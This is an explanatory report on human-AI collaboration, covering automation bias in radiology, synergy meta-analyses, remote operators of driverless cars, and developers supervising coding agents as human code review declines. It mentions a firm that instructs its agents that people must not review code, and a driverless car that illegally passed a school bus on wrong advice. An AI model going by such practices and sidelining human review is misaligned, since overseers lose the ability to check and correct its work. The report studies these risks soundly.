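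For newcomers, the best-supported remedy is AI that gives hints instead of answers, because the school trial tested it directly. The hints prevented harm, but pupils who got them did no better in the exam than pupils without AI. Too little help can also fail. Fan describes a semester-long trial of 329 students, in which those whose AI feedback told them what to change were far more likely to revise their work than those whose feedback only prompted them to reflect.

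Practising without AI can also harm the people the work serves. A clinic that switched AI off for one examination in five would find a polyp in about 1.5 fewer patients in every 100, assuming its doctors had the same detection rates as the inexperienced Norwegian doctors. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recordings of earlier examinations, which would also let the clinic count how many known polyps each doctor missed. But they would not practise steering the camera, so recordings could replace only part of the unaided work.

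## Whether people and machines together judge better than either alone

A clinic that switches AI off so that its doctors can practise without it loses whatever the doctors and the AI system achieve together. Researchers can compare the performance of a person working with AI against that of the person alone, which is the result test of augmentation, or against whichever of the two does better alone. They call it synergy when the pair beats both.

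A person working with a machine can do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system alone 73 per cent, and people with AI advice 69 per cent.

The comparison that matters depends on what the employer can choose. If the law requires a person to review each decision, the relevant comparison is between that person's judgement with and without AI. An employer who could let the machine decide alone needs a reason to involve a person, such as synergy, which means that the two judge better together than either does alone.

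### A hundred experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments produced 370 results on different scales, so the researchers converted each to a standardised effect size. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If people working alone average 70 marks in a test, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of +0.64 means that people with AI average 76.4.

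| Experiments | Pair compared with | Average effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI | The better of the two | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | The better of the two | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between fixed options | The better of the two | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
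| Creating something, such as a text | The better of the two | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than AI at the task, but worse than AI alone when AI was better.

The hotel reviews fit the second pattern, and the same researchers found the first when they had people identify birds. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time, AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. If people and AI made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right for 95 per cent of the birds, so the pair came close to the best possible score. For the reviews the equivalent figure is 88 per cent, but the pair scored only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust their own answer and when to trust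 the machine's only if they are good at the task themselves.

They attribute the difference between choosing and creating to the routine parts that creative work usually includes, such as the standard paragraphs in a document, which AI can do while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI system each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but with so few results it could easily be chance.

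These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments predate today's language models and used fairly simple software that sorted cases into categories. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so if the reversal still holds, synergy should have become rarer. But the old pattern may not apply, because a person can question a current system about its answer, which was impossible with most of the older ones.

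The experiments also needed a score for AI working alone, so they can only compare performance on tasks with a measurable result, such as predicting, diagnosing or checking. They show little about value judgements, such as how much risk a patient should accept, because researchers have no correct answer to score those against.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is one reason human-machine pairs fall short. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

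| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 scans, or 70 per cent. Based on the figures in the table, the very experienced radiologists, who were the best group, were right on roughly 71 per cent, hardly better than blind acceptance. The inexperienced radiologists were right on roughly 62 per cent. They did worse because they gave a wrong rating for a fifth of the scans where the suggestion was right, and seldom corrected the suggestions that were wrong.

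The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how well they would have rated the same scans unaided. A newer pilot study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, made that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The 60 scans included 14 cancers that the system missed. Readers typically found 71 per cent of these cancers without AI and only 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that with AI their gaze also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these scans, perhaps because they took the absence of a mark to mean there was less to look for.

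However, the readers sometimes overruled the system. Of the scans it had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39 per cent with AI, compared with 21 per cent of the same scans without it. Readers may have called fewer women back in the second round whatever the system showed, which would produce both changes. The study had ten readers and an unusually large share of AI errors, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect. Chen's team concludes that developers should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding more marks to do this, because readers took 34 seconds on scans with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on scans with none.

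### Misjudging how much the machine adds

People can also rely on AI too little. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI predictions made no difference on average.

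Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came partly from the same evidence. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases to a radiologist alone or to AI alone, and only rarely to both together.

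In a made-up example, a surveyor and a machine each estimate a house's value, and neither is too high or too low on average. In tens of thousands of pounds, the standard deviation of the errors is 2 for the surveyor and 1 for the machine. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is therefore 4 for the surveyor and 1 for the machine.

If their errors are unrelated, the most accurate way to combine the estimates is to give the surveyor's a weight of 0.2 and the machine's a weight of 0.8. The combined estimate then has a variance of

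0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8

This is lower than the machine's 1, so the pair beats both of its members. But suppose that both relied on the recent sale of a house next door. If the buyer overpaid, both estimates will be too high. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the same weights give

0.8 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.5 × 2 × 1) = 1.12

The surveyor and the machine together now do worse than the machine alone, though still far better than the surveyor alone. The people who judged hotel reviews had the same mixed result.

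| Correlation between errors | Variance if the surveyor assumes they are independent | Variance with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that most of the loss comes from the shared evidence itself. As the correlation rises, the surveyor's estimate adds less, and at 0.5 its best weight is zero. Wrongly assuming independence still gives it some weight, which makes the combined estimate less accurate than it would be without the surveyor's.

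The radiologists' other mistake, giving the machine too little weight, is harmful even if the errors are unrelated. A surveyor who averages the two estimates gives the machine a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The variance is then 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1, or 1.25, which is also worse than the machine alone.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses the mistake about independence, which economists call correlation neglect, to work out when a machine should decide alone. It measures overlap by λ, the share of the machine's information that the person already has. In the house example, λ is 0.25 because the errors have a covariance of 1 and the surveyor's variance is 4. The surveyor has only a quarter as much information as the machine, so with this overlap the machine has all of the surveyor's information, and the best weight for the surveyor's estimate is zero.

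Let R be the machine's precision divided by the person's, where precision is one divided by the variance. If nobody has any other information about the answer, the model's condition for the machine alone to beat the pair simplifies to

R > (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ

The machine has to be about 5.9 times as precise as the person when the overlap is 0.1, about 2.7 times when it is 0.25, and only 1.6 times when it is 0.5. The machine in the example is four times as precise as the surveyor, well above the threshold of 2.7.

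The paper argues that overlap stays roughly constant within a field as AI improves, because better systems draw more information from the same sources. If so, and if people keep making the same mistake, the machine will eventually pass the threshold. In the same model, however, someone who weighted the evidence perfectly would never make the result worse. The paper therefore recommends teaching people about shared evidence, designing displays that separate new information from what people already know, and training AI to predict what people tend to miss.

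Shared evidence matters for yes-or-no judgements too. In one of the paper's examples, one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them is available and flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 per cent. If they work from different evidence and both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83 per cent. But if the AI system only reanalyses what the doctor has already seen and always agrees with her, the chance stays at 6.5 per cent when both flag the patient. A doctor who took the agreement as confirmation might then treat someone who very probably does not have the disease.

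Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that synergy is well documented when researchers collect separate judgements from people and AI and combine them statistically. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an example with over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. These findings suggest that people often have something to add, but that much of it is lost when one person sees the machine's answer and has to decide how far to follow it.

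### Relaxing when the machine is good

A person who knows that a machine is usually right has less reason to examine each case. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether a more accurate machine can therefore lead to worse joint decisions. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI system, a good one, a less good one or none, and told them which they had. The job required mathematical ability, and the applications came from people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could compare the recruiters' choices with the applicants' mathematics scores.

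Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent longer on each application, were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and improved over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference. They could improve on poor advice, but when the advice was perfect they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model in which a recruiter can either accept the machine's recommendation or make the effort to check it, which always reveals the right answer. Suppose checking is worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 10 percentage points. If the machine's recommendation is 85 per cent likely to be right, the recruiter checks it, and accuracy is 100 per cent. If a better machine's recommendation is 95 per cent likely to be right,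 checking would add only 5 points, so the recruiter accepts it and accuracy falls to 95 per cent.

In this model the recruiter's choice is reasonable, given the consequences of a mistake for them. But it becomes a problem if the mistake harms the employer more, since a bad hire may stay for years. Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes get better results from lower-quality AI. Paying recruiters for the errors they catch would address the same problem without making the machine worse. The case for lower-quality AI also has a limit, because in his model accuracy rises again as the machine approaches perfection and hardly any errors remain to be caught.

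Later accounts have overstated the experiment's findings. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a claim from a popular book by Ethan Mollick that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". The experiment measured recruiters' effort and accuracy over 44 applications while they had AI. Some of them tried less hard, but only a later test without AI could show whether they had lost skill.

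### Learning when to trust it

Most of the people in these experiments had little chance to find out how good their machine was. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Typically, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never learned whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any conditions in which participants did learn this.

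Human-AI pairs tended to do better when people received feedback, especially if the AI system also explained its advice. With both explanations and feedback, the pair outperformed its stronger member by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse than that member by 0.31. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This could explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on average, since people have difficulty evaluating explanations if they never find out which ones were sound.

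Giving people quick feedback is a promising idea, but the evidence for it is weak. The estimate of +0.30 has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Many workplaces also cannot supply quick feedback. For example, a radiologist may learn about a missed cancer a year later or never.

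Feedback may also teach people to agree with a better machine rather than to improve on its judgement. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had detailed data, participants gradually learned to agree with an AI system that was better than they were, provided the task gave them useful clues. That would remove the loss from pairing a person with a stronger machine, but a person who agrees with the machine nearly every time has little influence on the result.

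Another approach, debate, helps people judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. Margondai and colleagues describe experiments in which AI models argued for opposing answers before a less capable judge. When the models had information that the judge lacked, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent. In other settings the gains shrank or disappeared.

### Stronger AI systems

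In newer studies, AI alone more often outperforms people alone. Margondai and colleagues report a 2024 trial in which physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians who used it therefore gained almost nothing, although it could have improved their scores a great deal.

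A person working with a machine can also do worse than the person alone. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 study of consultants who used AI. On tasks the AI could handle, they completed 12 per cent more work and finished 25 per cent faster than consultants without it. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The AI system was the same in both cases, so a firm needs to know which of its tasks are beyond the machine, and those tasks change with each new model.

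*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced MAI-DxO, a much stronger diagnostic system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. Researchers tested the system in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports the results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
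|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that the physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally send the very hard cases to specialists or a team. That objection is weaker for the emergency cases, which were of a common kind, and the gap was still 33 percentage points for those. IT之家 adds that much of the system's success came from its underlying AI models, and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents improved their performance further. Newer models may widen the gap, then.

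The study compared AI with physicians but did not test physicians who used the system, so it gives no direct evidence about pairs. It does show how hard it would be for a pair to do better than either alone. If a physician and MAI-DxO made their mistakes independently, only the system would be right in 53 per cent of the very hard cases, and only the physician in 6 per cent. When just one of them was right, it would therefore be the system almost nine times out of ten. On the emergency cases, it would be the system more than four times out of five. A physician could improve on the system only by recognising the few cases where the physician was right and the system was wrong, and otherwise leaving its diagnosis alone.

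EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. Real patients can be vague or withhold information, and a doctor at the bedside may notice things that nobody has entered into a computer. Contextual information of this kind helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

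### Dividing the cases

In all the pairs so far, a person and a machine judged the same case, and the person then decided how to use the machine's answer. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports that Agarwal's co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol want radiology departments to give radiologists and AI separate roles instead. They think the evidence favours neither complete automation nor having AI assist with everything.

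The strongest evidence for changing the roles comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, AI first scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

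Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results of their trial in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They had randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
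| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, so they include cancers that the readers missed. According to AusDoc's headline, AI reduced them by 12 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and it did. The rise in the share of cancers found is better evidence of an improvement, because it was statistically significant and came with no increase in false alarms.

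The radiologists also had 44 per cent less to read, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That implies about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, so roughly seven scans in eight had a single reader. AI replaced the second radiologist's judgement on those scans, but a radiologist still looked at every one. Any cancers missed because of automation bias did not cancel out the benefit.

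MASAI shows that radiologists using AI can do at least as well as a larger number of radiologists without it, in ordinary practice and on a large scale. It does not show that radiologists and AI together do better than either alone, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. It also cannot separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking them. Sorting may have helped by directing the radiologists' attention to the riskiest scans, whereas the marks are the same kind of advice that misled readers in the smaller experiments.

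Dividing cases between people and machines can work even when combining their opinions does not. Suppose a machine can flag the cases it is likely to judge correctly.

| | Easy for the machine (80 per cent of cases) | Hard for the machine (20 per cent) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine correct | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Person correct | 80% | 75% | 79% |
| Machine does the easy cases, person the hard ones | 95% | 75% | 91% |

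Dividing the cases so that the person judges the ones the machine finds hard beats either alone, even though the person is worse than the machine overall. Nobody has to decide how much to trust anyone's advice. The division works only if the machine can identify its hard cases, because no person will see those it gets wrong with confidence. In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan to guard against this, which required more reading.

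The benefit of the division also depends on how well people judge the hard cases when they no longer see the easy ones. If their accuracy on the hard cases fell from 75 to 50 per cent because they lacked practice, the employer would do no better than with the machine alone.

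## How operators' work changes

Giving some of the work to a machine also changes the jobs of the people who do the rest. Four questions help to compare occupations: which tasks people stopped doing, which new ones they took on, how many people remained, and what kind of judgement they now exercise. Airline crews have experienced such changes for decades, whereas software developers have seen most of theirs in the last two years.

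### The flight engineer

Many early jet airliners carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots at a panel for the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. The engineer moved fuel between tanks, watched for drifting readings, and worked out what to do if a pump or generator failed.

Around 1980, aircraft makers automated much of the flight engineer's work. The new systems ran themselves in normal flight, and screens in front of the pilots listed any faults in order of urgency. The largest American pilots' union wanted to keep a third crew member, but a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely. Early versions of the Boeing 747 had a flight engineer, while the 747-400, which entered service in 1989, needs only two pilots.

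The pilots took over part of the flight engineer's judgement. The rest went to the designers of warning systems, who decide years in advance which faults matter most and what the crew should do about each. This works well for faults the designers have foreseen. When an unforeseen fault occurs, the pilots have to diagnose it without a colleague whose whole job was to know the aircraft's systems. On Air France flight 447, for example, the screen listed consequences of the fault but not its cause.

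Pilots' work has shifted from flying towards managing systems. They now enter the route into a computer, choose which automatic mode should follow it, and check that the aircraft does what they intended. Few of these tasks existed when pilots flew by hand. Automation has barely changed their value judgements. The captain still decides whether to divert for a sick passenger and how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a storm.

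### One pilot in cruise

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has studied whether airlines could reduce crews further. Under "extended minimum crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns sleeping, and they might then need fewer pilots. A more ambitious proposal would have a single pilot for the whole flight.

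The study examined whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This conclusion concerns the evidence and doesn't establish how much more dangerous a lone pilot would be. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends even single-pilot operations.

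AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA has not started writing rules for reduced crews and will consider them as part of its work on a "smart cockpit". The agency first wants systems that manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic safety backups. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that a decision on rules is unlikely before the end of the decade.

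Most of the list concerns what the second pilot does for the first. A colleague notices when someone is ill, overloaded or about to make a mistake. Airlines could automate nearly all of the flying and still need a second person for this. A system that monitored the pilot's health would reverse the usual arrangement, in which a person watches a machine, and would come close to what Fitts and his co-authors proposed in 1951.

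### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi steers, watches for hazards and follows the route by itself. When it meets something it cannot interpret, it can send a request to a person in an office, perhaps on another continent. In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these people do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its remote staff give information or advice and cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Five of the others described much the same arrangement.

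Tesla replied that its remote operators can take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo replied that it has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training.

Remote agents make small decisions. When a Motional car encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a remote agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Tasks for Waymo's agents range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle, and a more senior team deals with collisions, the police and towing.

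In all these cases the vehicle's software decides whether and when to act on the suggestion. This is nearly the reverse of level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since the person often proposes the action and the computer approves it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not every car is on the road at once, so mileage is a better measure of the workload. The cars drive over four million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which comes to about 340 miles for each agent-hour. At an average speed of 20 miles an hour, 17 taxi drivers would cover that distance in an hour. The comparison leaves out the mechanics, cleaners and others who look after the cars.

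The ratio of agents to cars may change as Waymo grows. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 by October 2026. At one agent for every 43 cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty, but Waymo says its cars send fewer requests per mile than they used to.

Agents at Waymo wait in a pool, answer a car's request in seconds and return to the pool. They do not watch the cars, which spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not do well. But they know nothing about the journey when a request arrives, and they lack the time her plant operators took to get a feel for the process. As a safeguard, the car keeps driving or pulls over while it waits for an answer, and it usually resolves the problem before the agent replies.

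The companies also say that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice, but one incident casts doubt on this. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The car had rightly requested help, but its software did not catch the agent's mistake.

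A single incident is weak evidence of how often this happens, and all seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the safety of these vehicles depends on human judgement. Working conditions also vary, and there is no federal standard for them. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

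Motional's figures show how the remaining tasks can change. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the software improved, the share fell to about 6 per cent. Agents now get different kinds of cases, but because these figures are shares of the total, they do not show whether agents have less to do. Motional also uses the paths its agents have reviewed as training data to reduce the need for help in future. Agrawal and colleagues expected machines to learn from human corrections in this way.

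### Developers who supervise AI agents

Software developers used to write code, and many now give the writing to AI agents. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied what developers do instead. They watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes, each on a task from their own project, and had them think aloud and then draw a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers started from Sheridan's five stages of supervisory control, which run from planning to learning, and ended up with seven:

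- planning, which includes writing down the goal, the limits and what counts as success;
- monitoring the agent as it works;
- waiting, while doing something else;
- reviewing the finished work;
- teaching, or telling the agent what to correct;
- fixing the code by hand;
- updating files that will guide agents on later tasks.

Developers who use coding agents now regard waiting as an ordinary stage of their work, whereas a pilot who stopped watching the autopilot would be neglecting the job. While they wait, some developers start another agent on a different task, and one study participant said he might watch YouTube. They can do this because an agent's mistake usually harms nobody until someone puts the code into use. The drawback is that they later have to review work they did not follow.

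Reviewing also reveals what the plan left out. One developer explained that a plan cannot capture all of his intent, so the agent guesses, and he discovers the guesses only when he looks at the result. Developers therefore decide some of what the software should do during review, when they see a feature and realise that it isn't what they wanted.

Park and colleagues then used their seven stages to analyse 102 discussion threads on Reddit, with almost 13,000 comments. In the 30 threads they read first, a third of the relevant passages were about reviewing and 7 per cent about monitoring. These shares measure what developers choose to write about, not how they spend their time.

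Developers in these threads also delegated supervision to machines. Some had a second agent, often from another company, review the first agent's code and send it back until there was nothing left to correct. Others wrote small programs that run a test after every change, even if the agent would not have run one. Developers still made the difficult decisions about how the parts of a system fit together, as well as small corrections that take longer to explain than to make. One periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without AI, "just to keep the map in my head". Bainbridge recommended a similar practice for plant operators.

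The study describes what developers do but does not test whether it works. The participants had seen Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided their work. Most of the threads came from a forum for users of one coding agent, and the researchers chose those with the most passages about supervision, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented.

### More code and the same number of hours

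Reviewing takes up more of a developer's job as writing code becomes faster. Suppose a team has 350 hours a week, and each change takes three hours to write and half an hour to review. The team can complete 100 changes and spends 50 hours reviewing them. If AI cuts the writing time to half an hour, the team can complete 350 changes, but reviewing takes 175 hours, half of the week. If the team limits reviewing to 50 hours, it can write 600 changes but has only five minutes to review each.

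*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double their output within a year, which he measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The monthly average per active developer rose from 21 pull requests in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

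AI use by individual developers probably explains only part of the increase in output. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of colleagues in the same months. They estimated that output rose by about 12 per cent when developers started using AI, and that the gain had reached about 46 per cent by April 2026, after months of use. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at the same time and may or may not have come from AI. Even the 46 per cent estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

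The typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers worked only about one more day a month, so the extra changes do not seem to have been padding. The gain was large in code the company had started since 2022, but small and statistically uncertain in older code. Developers and AI agents may have to understand more before changing older systems.

The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, but with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The next table combines these figures to show roughly what happened to every 100 changes in early 2025 and to the corresponding 310 later.

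| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers together commented on more changes than before, so the company's developers had not stopped reviewing carefully. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. Nearly all the growth in the number of changes was in those that people approved without comment or never looked at.

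### What the reversal rate misses

The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so the company could argue that the lost reviews did not matter. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but a reversal rate misses several kinds of harm.

Developers can reverse a mistake only after someone notices it, and fewer people now read the code. They also correct many mistakes with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. However, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. Code that works but is hard to understand may cause no trouble for years.

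A failure rate can also fall while the number of failures grows, and customers are affected by the number rather than the rate. Reversals per developer rose 1.4 times, but changes as a whole rose faster.

The decline in reviewing extends beyond one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64 per cent for AI-assisted changes and by 54 per cent for other changes.

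Comments per line fell for both kinds of code change, which suggests that something besides the treatment of AI-written code is different. Some of the changes not identified as AI-written probably contained AI code that the researchers could not detect. Reviewers with more code to read may also have less time for each change, including those their colleagues wrote by hand. Comments per line will also drop if changes get longer and reviewers write the same number of comments on each.

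### Whether review is the bottleneck

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Most of the gain disappears between writing code and delivering useful software, and review is a plausible cause.

Evidence from the company that doubled its output supports this. After the announcement, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others of similar size to go from first human review to acceptance. They attracted slightly more comments but no more rounds of correction, so the delay probably came from reviewers rather than from authors reworking the code. However, the company still accepted most changes because many bypassed the human reviewers, so human review limits output only where a firm requires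 it.

Other steps could hold up releases too. A team has to decide what to build, test how the parts work together and persuade customers to use the result. If AI makes it easy to write features that few people want, reviewing them faster will not increase downloads.

Developers disagree about the remedy. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and another that wants people involved in every review. The software company StrongDM takes the first view and instructs its agents that people must not review code. Others would keep human review for selected concerns.

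Having AI do some of the code review may not relieve people much. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers said that AI review improved quality and speed. Yet those who used it were no less likely to have difficulty keeping up, though this may be because developers who were already struggling were the most eager to try it. According to the study, growing volume can also tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip reviews.

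### A modelled redesign of the Civil Service

Evidence about office work is thinner. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) studied the British Civil Service using 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job advertisements. They used eight AI models to estimate how much of each task current AI could do. They then used a language model to redesign 10,000 jobs, but no department has carried out these redesigns.

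Job titles are a poor guide to the estimates. Differences between tasks within the same job accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, while profession and grade together explained only 4 per cent. Jobs with the same average can also have very different prospects. Suppose AI could do half of the work in each of two jobs. In one, it could do half of every task, and in the other, it could do five of ten tasks completely and none of the rest. A manager could rebuild the second job around the five tasks that clearly remain.

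The proposed jobs had less administration and more assurance, much of it checking what AI had produced.

| Share of working time | Existing jobs | Proposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | 30.0% | 24.6% |
| Assurance | 8.7% | 14.5% |

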